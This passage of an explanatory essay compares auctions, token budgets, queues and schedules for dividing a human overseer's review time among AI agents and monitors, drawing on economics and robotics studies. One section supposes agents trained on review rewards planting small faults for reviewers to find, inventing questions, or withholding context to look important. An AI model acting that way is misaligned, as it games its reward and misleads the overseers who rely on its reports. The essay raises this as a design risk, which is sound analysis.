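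If bidders are charged only on success, a bidder that cannot influence its score does best to state its true value, even when the scores are wrong. Let v be what a useful review is worth to the bidder, c the price on success, and p the true chance of success. Winning brings the bidder p × (v − c) on average, which is positive whenever v is larger than c and p is above zero. The weakness of charging only on success is that a bidder with a worthless item risks nothing by bidding. Requiring a deposit that the bidder forfeits on failure would change this.

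Wrong scores do harm by putting the wrong items in front of the overseer. C's place is fairly safe, since C would lose it only if its score fell below 0.12. But if A's score dropped from 0.2 to 0.15, the best set would become B and C, and both A and D would lose their places.

The example is just as sensitive to time. If C needed 46 minutes, A, C and D would no longer fit, and B and C would win. Bidders therefore have a reason to understate how long their items will take, so the overseer would have to stop reading when the stated time ran out or let someone else estimate the times. The calculation also ignores tiredness. The overseer might do well to read C first, while fresh, but the auction selects items without ordering them.

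A reserve price of 1 token per minute would not change A's and D's payments, but would raise C's from 36 to 45 tokens, or 150 on success.

Two bidders may also want the same item reviewed. Suppose two agents are waiting for the answer about time zones, which is worth 15 to one and 10 to the other. The auctioneer should add their bids, because one answer serves both. Under VCG, each pays only for the difference its own bid makes, so on success they pay 10 and 5. Together they pay 15, whereas a single bidder who valued the answer at 25 would have paid 20. An owner could exploit this by splitting one bid between two agents, which is another reason to tie bids to owners' accounts.

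### What is known about knapsack auctions

The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of objects that fits into a limited space. Aggarwal and Hartline, in *Knapsack Auctions*, study the version in which only the bidders know what their objects are worth but everyone knows the sizes. They had search advertising in mind, where one advertiser may need many more showings over a day than another to get a click, and so takes up more of the page's capacity.

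Their paper relies on an earlier theorem that also applies to review time. In an auction without random choices, honest bidding is best exactly when raising a winning bid never makes it lose and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. (The theorem also assumes that the auctioneer never pays bidders or charges them more than they bid.) The prices on success in the example meet both conditions. The paper's assumption that everyone knows the sizes is harder to satisfy, because nobody knows for certain before a review starts how long it will take.

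The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but VCG guarantees honesty only if the auctioneer finds the exact best set. According to lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania, the guarantee fails even when the auctioneer reaches 99% of the best total. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a fast method that also reaches 99% but satisfies the first condition, so charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won restores honesty.

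An overseer probably doesn't need it. If review times are in whole minutes, a standard program can fill in a table with one row for each item and one column for each minute. For 1,000 items and an eight-hour day, that is 480,000 entries, which takes well under a minute. The program has to repeat this once for each winner to calculate the payments.

A simpler rule would be easier to explain. *Strategic Bidding in Knapsack Auctions* (Khezr, Mohan and Page, 2024) studies auctions that accept bids in descending order of bid per unit of size and stop at the first object that doesn't fit. In the uniform-price version, every winner pays the rate bid by that first loser. If the tie between A and C goes to A, C's bid sets the rate at 2 tokens per minute, so D pays 10, B pays 24 and A pays 20. Honest bidding is the best strategy, and an overseer could announce the result as a single price per minute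 of their time.

Khezr and colleagues also tested three payment rules in laboratory experiments and in simulations where learning programs placed the bids. The uniform price produced the most honest bidding and the most efficient results. Charging winners their own bids, or the next-highest bid as in GSP, raised more revenue, but revenue hardly matters if the payments are tokens that go back to the bidders.

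C would still lose under the simpler rule. Khezr and colleagues mention a safeguard for such cases: take the single highest bidder if its object is worth more than everything on the list combined. That would give C the hour, for a total of 90. The safeguard always achieves at least half of the best possible total, but here the exact method gets 130.

### How the auctioneer forms the score

The bidder's track record is a natural starting point for the scores in the example. Suppose reviewers have checked 30 warnings from the monitor behind C and found 4 useful. Because that sample is small, and a new monitor would have no record at all, the auctioneer might add ten imaginary reviews, one of them useful, to every bidder's record. The monitor behind C would then have 5 useful reviews in 40, or odds of 1 to 7.

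An AI system then reads the warning and the code, and rates the problem "probably serious". Suppose it has given this rating to 60% of the items that proved useful and 20% of those that didn't. The rating is three times as common among useful items, so the odds triple to 3 to 7. That is a chance of 0.3, the score in the table.

The auctioneer can treat the bidder's confidence in the same way. A confidence of 90% should raise a warning's score if the monitor assigns it only to warnings that usually prove correct. If the monitor assigns 90% to every warning, the figure is equally common among useful and useless ones and has no effect.

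Multiplying the odds like this assumes that each source adds something new. A fluent, alarming warning may impress the first reader for the same reason the monitor was confident in it, and the auctioneer would then count one piece of evidence twice. Records also cover only reviewed items, so the auctioneer needs the random audits to learn about the rest. Bidders, like advertisers, also have a reason to change their behaviour to raise their scores.

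### Letting a model read first

The first reading matters a lot because an overseer can't know what an item is worth before reading it, and by then the time has been used. Sellers of information face a similar problem, which economists call the buyer's inspection paradox. Buyers need to see information to judge its value, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it.

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market called the Information Bazaar to get around this problem. A language model acting for the buyer posts a question and a budget. Sellers' programs offer passages of text, each with a price. The model reads the best candidates in full, decides which to buy, and forgets the rest, so sellers lose nothing by showing them.

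The sellers offered passages from 725 research papers on language models. The researchers used 110 questions, each written by a model from a particular passage, so they knew which passage answered each one. In tests of buying decisions, GPT-4 bought only the passage that answered the question about 17% more often when it could read the text than when it saw only the paper and section titles. The increase was about 18% for Llama 2 and 5% for GPT-3.5. Reading the text before buying also improved the answers that buyers put together from their purchases. When buyers saw only titles, their answers stopped improving after about $50 of simulated spending, but when they could read the text, their answers kept improving. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

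The order and price of the passages also affected which ones the models bought. When the researchers showed the same three passages in every possible order, GPT-3.5 tended to skip the first and Llama 2 favored the last. Llama 2 was also less likely to buy the right passage when its price was very low, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may not have these biases or may have different ones. An auctioneer could test its own first reader for order effects by shuffling the items. It should probably also hide the bids from that reader, because a reader that treated a high bid as a sign of quality would raise the score of an item that the bid had already moved up.

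Forgetting matters less for review because most bidders want their items read. It could still be useful if one overseer served several companies that kept secrets from each other.

A first reader may do its job well and still miss what the item leaves out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that raises the estimate to 40% and another that brings it back down to 20%. They value information by how much it improves a forecast under a logarithmic scoring rule, so a buyer who sees only the first fact would value it at 0.31, and a buyer who sees both would value the pair at 0.04. A seller paid for apparent value will therefore withhold the second fact. Similarly, a monitor might report that a payment matches a known pattern of fraud and omit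 that the customer confirmed it by phone.

Their remedy is to let the inspecting model buy more information from the market about what it is inspecting, then information about that information, down to a fixed depth. The first reader of a warning could likewise ask other systems for missing context before scoring it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also show why whoever makes the final decision needs the extra information. In their example, a person can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes. The first round of offers includes the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. The second round, meant to help judge the first, includes the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the person no longer has that fact when choosing a meal, the best they can do is eat the rice. An overseer should likewise get the context that the first reader found along with the score.

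They prove that, before seeing any offers, a buyer would expect to do at least as well under this procedure as under any other that bases decisions on purchased information. They have also built a working server, but the evidence so far is proofs, not measurements.

### What the bids are made of

The simplest way to bid is with money. Owners would have an obvious reason not to waste it, and a company could charge review time to each department's budget. But the time would go to the departments with the most to spend, and a monitor that looks for security holes earns no money to bid with.

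Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, had the same worry when it redesigned its system. Prendergast, an economist who served on the design committee, explains in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017) that with real money, a food bank's share would have depended on how good it was at raising funds.

Until 2005, Feeding America kept food banks in a queue, ordered by how much food each had received per poor person in its area. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept a truckload, and a load it refused still counted as food received. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food that the food banks handled and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to an Idaho food bank that already had a warehouse full of them. An overseer who assigns review time centrally may know just as little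 about what each agent needs.

Since July 2005, food banks have bid for truckloads of food in an artificial currency called shares, which has no use outside the system. The charity holds two sealed-bid auctions each weekday, and winners pay what they bid. Prendergast argued for a second-price auction, but the committee preferred a rule that everyone could understand immediately. Every night, the system redistributes the shares spent that day among the food banks in proportion to need. The charity also adjusts the total supply of shares when the supply of food changes, to keep prices steady enough that food banks can use past prices to guide their bids.

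The prices showed how different the food banks' needs were. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, while the old system had treated all pounds as equal. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that rise the auction caused. The system was still running in November 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

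In his earlier paper, Prendergast gives two main reasons why it worked. The first is that over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that doesn't find what it wants can save its shares and wait. Routine questions can wait too, but a warning about a payment that goes out tonight can't. The second is that food banks last for decades, so they have reason to save. An agent that exists for one afternoon has no such reason, though its owner might.

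Credit might help with urgent items. Smaller food banks can borrow enough shares to compete for the most popular loads, then repay the debt with at least half of the shares they receive each night. About 11% of winning bids used credit between 2008 and 2011. A monitor that rarely finds anything, but occasionally finds something serious, could borrow in the same way.

Food banks also differ from bidders for review because a food bank bears the consequences of misjudging its need for potatoes, whereas other people may suffer if nobody reads a monitor's warning.

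### Why tokens can work, and who decides how many each bidder gets

Similar markets allocate places on university courses and time on cloud computing platforms, according to *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023). *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies*, by Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer, shows when people would bid carefully with a currency that buys nothing else. It gives two general ways to turn a single auction with money into a repeated one with tokens. As the number of rounds grows, the gain from dishonest bidding and the loss of performance both shrink towards zero.

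*A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes one such conversion. A planner estimates what each user would spend if the auctions used money, then issues about that many tokens at the start. If an honest owner would spend an average of 6 tokens a day over 100 days, the planner issues 600. Good and bad days mostly cancel out over that period, so honest bidding uses up roughly the whole budget. An owner who exaggerates runs out early, and one who holds back ends up with worthless tokens. The checkout agent that had only 10 tokens for a single day could not rely on that averaging.

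*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) uses a similar template for goods that serve several users at once, as a single answer about time zones would. Each user starts with tokens in proportion to its share and the number of rounds. Once a user's balance falls below the largest payment it could owe in a round, the system treats all its later bids as zero. In an auction for review time, this rule could zero out a monitor's bids just before an emergency, unless the monitor could borrow tokens.

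*The Remarkable Robustness of the Repeated Fisher Market* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2019) studies auctions closer to the food banks', in which winners pay their own bids. It defines a bidder's ideal as the most it could get while leaving everyone else a share in proportion to their tokens. Over many rounds, each bidder can guarantee itself at least about half of that ideal, whatever the others do and without knowing what they want.

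These results assume that a bidder's needs in one period don't predict its needs in the next. That is often untrue of software, where one bad update can produce a week of urgent warnings. Most of the theory also gives bidders a fixed stock of tokens for a limited number of rounds, as *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) notes, whereas the food banks get theirs back every night. A planner who has to estimate future spending will struggle when the agents change every few months.

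Whoever issues the tokens also decides whose problems get attention. If the monitor behind C has only 100 tokens and can't borrow, it can't bid 300. With a bid of 100, C has a weight of 30, less than the 36 it needs, so the overseer reads A, B and D. The security warning then waits because of the monitor's budget, even if no one decided that it should.

Feeding America could base its budgets on a count of poor people, and KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) reports that food banks in poorer areas still get more shares. Review time has no equally obvious measure of need. A company could base the budgets on how much harm each kind of failure might do, but it would have to estimate that harm before the auction, and the estimates would matter at least as much as the choice between GSP and VCG.

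### When winning attention becomes a training reward

A developer might instead build the auction into an agent's training. When the agent won a review slot and the review proved useful, it would earn reward, the signal that makes a model more likely to repeat a behaviour.

Earlier software has worked somewhat like this. Bohte and Gerding, in *Competitive Market-based Allocation of Consumer Attention*, simulated agents that learned to bid for each shopper's momentary attention. Wei, Moreau and Jennings (2005), in *A market-based approach to recommender systems*, designed a market in which programs bid for places in a browser's sidebar to recommend items to a user. A program paid if it won a place, and could earn a reward when the user made a selection. In simulation, the market ranked the recommendations by how good users would find them, and the programs' own ratings came to match the users'.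 Wei, Jennings and colleagues (2008) later ran an evaluation with real users and found that the combined system did better than any single recommender in it.

Those programs could learn what to recommend and how much to bid. A language model can also change the work it asks someone to review. Suppose the developer rewards the agent behind D with the value of each useful review, minus its price. The agent's expected gain from its question about time zones is 0.8 × (25 − 20) = 4. It can expect to gain again if it comes up with another question of the same kind, or asks one it could have answered alone. If a review counts as useful whenever it leads to a change, the agent could even leave a small fault in its work for the reviewer to find. Charging the agent for review time without any reward would instead teach it to avoid review.

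As the example of the two facts suggests, an agent rewarded for how important its item looks on inspection also has a reason to leave out context that would make it look less important. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different training reward. Copies of a model take turns adding information, and at the end each is rewarded for how much its contribution improved the decision, judged with everything the later copies revealed. A copy that gave a misleading warning would then lose its reward once another copy supplied the missing context.

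They admit that this can fail when the truth is hard to defend. In their example, a correct piece of information has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to make, and answering it costs 100, so the model does better by saying nothing.

A developer could avoid these incentives by keeping the auction's results out of training, while the owners' accounts still gained and lost tokens. That would take deliberate effort, because a log of which messages won a reviewer's time could end up in the training data, and a model could learn from it how to win that time, even if nobody intended the tokens as a reward.

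## When does bidding do better than a queue or a central schedule?

Bidding is most useful when the people or systems that know what a review is worth have a reason to misstate it. In the sixty-minute example, the auctioneer chose items A, C and D before calculating any payments, which served only to discourage false bids. A company that owns all the agents and already knows what each review is worth can use the same calculation to choose the same items without using tokens.

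### What the payments add

Applying simpler rules to the same four items shows how much the result depends on knowing their values. Each rule skips any item that doesn't fit in what remains of the hour, and the queue takes the items in alphabetical order, which is their assumed order of arrival.

| Rule | Items read | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A, B, D | 76 |
| Most likely to be useful first | B, D, A | 76 |
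| Highest expected value first | C, B | 126 |
| Best combination | A, C, D | 130 |

Most of the gain comes from knowing that C is worth 300 if its warning is sound. Finding the best combination adds only 4. An auction is one way to learn C's value, but the company could also just ask.

Asking works if the owners want what the company wants. If each owner cares mainly about its own project, stated values become unreliable because owners can exaggerate for free. Suppose the owners of A, B and D all multiply their values by ten, while C's owner stays honest. The overseer then reads A, B and D, and the total is back to 76. Payments discourage exaggeration. If only B's owner exaggerated, B would win a place, but under the VCG rule it would owe 44 tokens on success for a review worth 40.

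An auction is worth running only when the information is private and its holders have different interests. If the company can see the values for itself, it can ignore exaggeration.

Both conditions held at Feeding America. Its old queue worked as its designers intended. Prendergast reports that a food bank with 1% more need got 1.01% more food. But the charity didn't know what was already in each warehouse. Altmann's *Choice by Design* attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in food banks' stocks, so a single survey of their needs would soon have been out of date.

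Altmann estimates that the auction raised welfare as much as a 32.7% increase in food would have. Altmann's estimate in an earlier draft was 17.1%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the model. In the later version, 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% from offering loads in batches instead of one at a time. An overseer who let items collect for an hour and then compared them might get some of the benefit of batching without any bidding.

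The auction also took effort to set up. The design committee met for over a year, and food banks practised on the system for three months before it went live.

### What a queue can do

A queue needs little information. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes one for AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. The institution caps its reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week. Submitters with verified identities each get an allowance, and reviewers take submissions in order of entry. Software does the measuring and routing without judging content. This protects reviewers from overload, but an urgent warning has to wait behind everything submitted before it.

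In *Optimal Queue Design*, Che and Tercieux (2023) prove that, under a mild condition, the best rule is first come, first served with a limit on the queue's length. However, the designer in their model has to keep people willing to wait, whereas an overseer's main problem is that some items are worth far more than others.

A queue can also use an order other than arrival. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) tested three displays on people who helped robots search for victims. One showed a single request at a time in order of arrival, one showed every request, and one put the shortest job first. The shortest-first display matched the best result on every measure except missed victims, where it came second to order of arrival. Each of the other two did worst on some measures. Software can therefore usefully direct an operator's attention,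 but the best order depends on which mistakes matter most.

Queues become slow well before the reviewer is busy all the time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to the review of AI output:

average wait = (ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)) × ((1 + c²) ÷ 2) × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c measures how much review times vary compared with their average. If reviews average 12 minutes and c is 1, an item waits 48 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 228 minutes at 95%.

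Each extra minute spent on one item delays the others more when the queue is busy. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer who takes this into account lets more low-risk items through unchecked as the queue fills, so the delay works like a price without any payment.

A company could also charge that price openly. *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue* (Mendelson and Whang, 1990) shows how to set a fee for each priority level so that users' own choices produce the greatest total value. The operator has to know the typical delay costs, service times and demand of each class of user. This middle way between a queue and an auction would suit routine questions, whose typical delay costs a company can learn, better than rare warnings.

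### Robots that bid but don't pay

The closest system that anyone appears to have tested comes from robotics. Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, designed a bidding system for robots that share one human operator, who can take over one robot at a time. The robots don't know how good the operator is at each task. Before every step, each robot calculates

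bid = expected reward with the operator's help − expected reward without it.

Each robot bids the extra reward it expects from the operator's help. The operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid, and the winner pays nothing. For example, a robot that expects a reward of 10 alone and 14 with help bids 4, so it beats a robot that expects 20 alone and 22 with help, which bids 2.

Helping one robot also reveals how skilled the operator is, which tells the other robots when to ask. A robot that plans only for itself undervalues this information, so Costen and colleagues add a bonus for learning. In each robot's calculations, the reward for a step becomes

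(1 − α) × reward from the task + α × expected fall in uncertainty about the operator.

Uncertainty here means the variance of the robots' shared estimate of the operator's skill. They update that estimate each time the operator helps.

In the first test, Costen and colleagues compared bidding with a joint planner, which worked out two robots' actions together. Each robot had ten tasks to complete in order, designed so that one robot could learn things about the operator that would help the other. The joint planner took an average of 10.5 minutes per step. Bidding did equally well in 2 minutes per step when α was between 0.4 and 0.6, but worse when α was very low or very high. With three robots, the joint planner took about 193 minutes.

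In the second test, four robots crossed a simulated city and sometimes got stuck until the operator rescued them. Rewards were negative because every move subtracted from them. The robots averaged −132 with bidding and −200 with an earlier method from *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021).

This second result is little evidence about bidding itself, because the earlier method also gives help to the robot with the highest number. That number, called a Whittle index, is roughly the penalty for using the operator's time at which a robot would do equally well with or without help. The comparison mainly shows the value of learning about the operator, because Dahiya and colleagues assume that the operator's success rates are known, and Costen and colleagues hid them in the test. The earlier method computed its whole policy in about 15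 seconds, while Costen and colleagues gave each robot two minutes per bid.

The robots are programmed to cooperate by sharing what they observe and bidding honestly, so their bids are a way of dividing up one calculation. The operators were simulated, and their success rates were drawn at random and stayed the same throughout a run, so they never got tired. The study supports bidding as a shortcut for a central planner, but it doesn't test whether bidding gets honest information from agents with different interests.

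*A comparative study between centralized, market-based, and behavioral multirobot coordination approaches* (Dias and Stentz, 2003) also supports using bidding as a shortcut. In its simulations, the market method compared favorably in cost with the optimal central plan.

The learning bonus would be harder to keep in an auction with payments. An owner spending its own tokens has little reason to pay for information that mostly benefits others, so the auctioneer would have to add the bonus to the bid.

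### When the right order depends on who else is waiting

In most of these systems, each agent or robot gets a number based on its own situation, and the one with the highest number wins. Wang and colleagues show that this rule can put the wrong question first. In their model, an agent that is missing information can search for it, continue with other parts of its task, or ask a person who answers at most one question per period.

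One of their examples has three tasks, here called X, Y and Z, each waiting for a single fact.

| Task | Cost of one period's delay | Chance that searching finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 75% |
| Y | 1 | 10% |
| Z | 0.5 | 0% |

The person is always available, a question and its answer together cost 0.10, and a search costs 0.01. If only X and Y are waiting, the expected total cost is 6.100 when the person answers X first and 6.135 when the person answers Y first. Once Z joins them, the costs are 7.650 and 7.360 respectively, so the person should answer Y first, even though X and Y haven't changed.

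The order changes because the agent that doesn't get an answer searches in the meantime. X will probably find its fact, which leaves the person free for Z. Y probably won't, so it would still need the person in the next period, delaying Z.

The same numbers show what goes wrong when each agent bids only for its own item. Suppose an agent bids what it would save by getting an answer now instead of searching, and then asking in the next period if the search fails:

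- X bids 0.25 × 4.10 + 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.935.
- Y bids 0.90 × 1.10 + 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.90.

X wins whether or not Z is waiting. To correct this, the agents would have to include the expected cost of the next period in their bids. A VCG auction would charge 0.5 for that period, which is the cost of delaying Z. X has a 25% chance of needing the next period, so its bid rises by 0.125 to 1.06. Y has a 90% chance, so its bid rises by 0.45 to 1.35, and Y wins.

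Separate bids can therefore produce the right order here, but only if agents can predict future prices, which is harder than knowing what their own questions are worth. The bidding program in *Inference Auctions* spreads a budget over many rounds without a model of future demand, but an agent choosing between searching and asking would need some forecast of the price. Alternatively, agents could report their delay costs and chances of success, and the auctioneer could work out the order, but it would then need the central scheduler's algorithm as well as a payment rule.

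### Pricing the delay between pairs of tasks

Wang and colleagues' own solution is a central schedule that estimates how much tasks delay each other. The exact calculation grows too quickly with the number of tasks, so they solve it for each task alone and for every pair. The pairwise price of attention is

cost of two tasks that share a person − cost of each task with a person to itself.

Suppose two agents have nothing left to do but wait for answers from a person who is available half the time, and delays cost 4 per period for one agent and 1 for the other. The person answers the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two extra periods on average, so the pairwise price is 2. The scheduler adds all the pairwise prices, which no agent pays, to the costs of the single tasks and chooses the actions with the lowest estimated total.

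On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of 0.07% more than the best possible schedule, and at most 1.87% more. It cost 18% less on average than always asking about the most important task first, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once before asking.

A better test of the pairwise prices is to compare them with a scheduler that plans for each task but ignores the delays between tasks. In that comparison, the average saving was only 1.1% with three or four tasks. In separate simulations, the saving grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Even with 48 tasks, a decision took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer, so computing time is no reason to prefer an auction at that scale.

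Wang and colleagues also tested the method with AI agents that had to choose suppliers. The agents read documents and did the work, while a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, the pairwise method cost an average of 11.2% less than the scheduler that ignored delays, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When the person was always available and searching was still expensive, the two methods cost the same.

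The agents correctly recognized whether each search had succeeded, so the case study didn't test what happens when they get this wrong. The scheduler also needs to know how likely each search is to succeed and how often the person is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong estimates, the average excess cost stayed below 1%, but the worst case reached 10%.

Their results are also a reason not to charge a flat price per question. An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. In one case, under the best plan, adding a unit of work raised the chance of needing a human answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions they had since answered themselves also lowered total costs in some cases, even though the person ended up answering more often. A good price would depend on how much a question delays others, and an auction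 should let agents withdraw bids before the overseer starts reading.

### Learning from past reviews

A company that doesn't know where its AI makes mistakes can learn this from the reviews themselves. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, study a company that uses AI to predict people's answers to many questions, and can afford a fixed number of real answers to correct the predictions. A question is difficult if people's answers still vary a lot after the company has made the best use of the AI's predictions. If the difficulties were known, the best number of human answers for each question would be proportional to

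√(importance × difficulty ÷ cost per answer).

A question four times as difficult as another should therefore get twice as many answers. Because the difficulties are unknown, the algorithm first collects three answers per question to estimate them. It then repeatedly adds an answer to the question where one more seems likely to reduce the error most for its cost, giving extra weight to questions whose estimates are still uncertain.

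In a simulation with 100 questions, the algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer human answers than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. On a real survey with 68 questions and over 2,000 respondents, it needed up to 4.5% fewer. With fewer than about 1,650 answers in total, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate. The algorithm's lower accuracy came mostly from yes-or-no questions. When the early answers happened to agree, the algorithm rated the question as easy and stopped collecting answers to it too soon.

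An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent whose first few outputs were fine. Random audits would guard against this. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in a system that learns when to send cases to busy experts. The system gets feedback late, and only on the cases it sends.

Learning from past reviews doesn't require tokens or honest agents. But Ye and colleagues' algorithm is designed to make averages accurate, and would not identify a single payment that needs checking tonight. An agent or monitor may know about that payment before any pattern appears in past reviews.

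### What each method must know and whom it must trust

| Method | What the organiser must know | Whom the organiser must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | When each item arrived and who sent it | Senders not to flood the queue, unless it limits them |
| Risk ranking | How likely each item is to be wrong, and how much harm that would do | Whoever builds the scoring system and chooses the past cases it learns from |
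| Central schedule | The value, length and urgency of every item, and what agents can do while they wait | The agents or owners that report these facts |
| Auction | The quality scores and lengths, and how many tokens each owner should get | Bidders to value their items correctly and to care about losing tokens, and the auctioneer to score them fairly |

The auction relies on bidders' self-interest instead of trust in what they say. It still needs most of the estimates that a risk ranking needs, because the quality scores depend on them.

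A central schedule seems the better choice for one developer with ten coding agents. The developer owns all the agents, so they have no separate interests unless their training gives them some. Wang and colleagues' method can also easily handle that many tasks. A risk ranking suits a company that reviews thousands of similar outputs and has many past reviews to learn from. A queue may be enough if items are alike or reviewers have time to spare.

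The case for an auction is strongest when several departments or companies share scarce expert reviewers and each knows things about its own work that the others can't check. Even then, each could schedule its own agents centrally and submit only its most valuable items, so the auction would only have to divide review time among the departments or companies.

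## Can payment depend on whether the review proved useful?

When bidders know things about their work that nobody else can check beforehand, the review is the best test of their claims. The auctioneer can charge the bidder only when the review proves useful, but this lets bidders submit hopeless items for free. Alternatively, it can take a deposit and keep it when the review proves useless, which makes hopeless items expensive to submit.

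### Charging for success or for failure

Item C in the sixty-minute example, a monitor's warning of a security hole, had a value of 300 tokens, a quality score of 0.3 and a VCG payment of 36 tokens. The auctioneer could collect 36 tokens on average by charging 120 if the review proves useful, by charging 36 in advance whatever the review finds, or by keeping a deposit of about 51 (36 ÷ 0.7) if the review proves useless. The table shows the monitor's average gain from winning the slot for different true probabilities that its warning is sound.

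| True chance that the review is useful | Pay 120 if useful | Pay 36 in advance | Lose 51 if useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, as the score says | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 10% | 18 | −6 | −16 |
| 0% | 0 | −36 | −51 |

If a monitor pays only when a review proves useful, it can submit a great many warnings that each have a 1% chance of being right, and only the quality score limits them. The score falls as useless reviews accumulate, but the monitor can offset this by bidding more, because it is unlikely to have to pay. If its score fell from 0.3 to 0.03, it could raise its stated value from 300 to 3,000 and keep the same weighted bid. The auctioneer would have to cap bids, for example at the number of tokens the bidder holds.

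The deposit rule is easiest to see when the bidder has no other cost. Let p be the chance that the review proves useful, v its value to the bidder if it does, and b the deposit. The bidder gains v with probability p and loses b otherwise, so it submits the item only if

p × v > (1 − p) × b, which means p > b ÷ (v + b).

With v = 10 and b = 5, the bidder needs a chance of success above one third.

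A bidder with more to gain will take part at a much lower chance of a useful review. If a useful review is worth 100, the same deposit of 5 deters bidders only when that chance is below about 5%. A flat deposit can therefore keep out the wrong items. In the sixty-minute example, a deposit of 30 tokens would drive out A, the warning about an unusual payment, because its bidder would expect to gain 20 tokens and lose 24. D, the question about time zones, would stay, even though the two items had the same weighted bid. To require at least a one-third chance from every bidder, the auctioneer would have to set each deposit at half the value of a useful review, which gives bidders a reason to understate that value.

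Deposits, unlike charges on success, make honest bidding the best strategy only when the quality score is right. If C's monitor estimated its chance of success at 10%, its best stated value under the deposit rule would be about 78 tokens, not 300. The auctioneer could no longer read the value of a review directly from the bid, but the bid would reflect the monitor's private estimate, and the weak warning would lose.

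### What a reviewer's mistakes do to the threshold

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises a useful item. Suppose the reviewer rejects a quarter of useful items by mistake, and the bidder then loses both the benefit and the deposit. The chance of success falls from p to 0.75p, and the threshold rises from 33% to 44%. If the reviewer rejects half of them, the threshold is 67%. Once the reviewer rejects two thirds, even a bidder that is certain its item is useful should not bid.

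If the reviewer also accepts a fifth of the useless items, and a mistaken acceptance is worth as much to the bidder as a correct one, the threshold drops to 24%, which lets weaker items in.

Reviewers probably also make more mistakes with some bidders than with others. One monitor's warnings might be right half the time but so hard to follow that the reviewer misses 40% of the correct ones. Its chance of success would be 30%, and it would leave. Another monitor that is right only 36% of the time would stay if anyone could confirm its warnings at a glance. The deposit would then favor warnings that are easy to confirm over warnings that are more often right.

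### Attention bonds

*An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2004) describes a deposit of this kind for email, called an attention bond. A stranger places a small sum, set by the recipient, with a third party, which must confirm the deposit before the message is delivered. After opening the message, the recipient may keep the money for any reason. If she does nothing, the sender gets it back after a while. People she already knows go on a list of senders who need no bond. Because she judges the message after reading it, a misleading subject line doesn't help the sender.

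Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, compared the bond with a flat tax on messages and with a perfect filter, which costs nothing and blocks exactly the messages the recipient would not want to read. In an invented example of their model, each possible message is worth between 0 and 10 cents to its sender and between −5 and 3 cents to the recipient, after allowing for the time she spends reading it. Every value is equally likely, the two values are unrelated, and sending is free. The table gives the average result per possible message, in cents.

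| Rule | Recipient | Sender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free email | −1.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Perfect filter | 0.56 | 1.88 | 2.44 |
| Tax of 1 cent, passed on to the recipient | 0.00 | 4.05 | 4.05 |
| Bond of 5.5 cents, which the recipient always keeps | 2.03 | 1.01 | 3.04 |

The perfect filter does worst overall because it blocks every message that would cost the recipient anything, including one that costs her 1 cent and is worth 9 cents to the sender. With a bond, the sender can compensate her. Loder and colleagues show that the bond beats the filter under a fairly broad range of conditions, though not always.

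However, the recipient sets the bond too high. Her best choice is 5.5 cents, half the difference between the most a message can be worth to a sender (10 cents) and what the average message is worth to her (−1 cent). At that price, more than half of the messages are no longer sent. The best bond for everyone together is 1 cent, the amount the average message costs her. At 5.5 cents she is much better off than with free email, but the combined benefit to her and the senders is lower.

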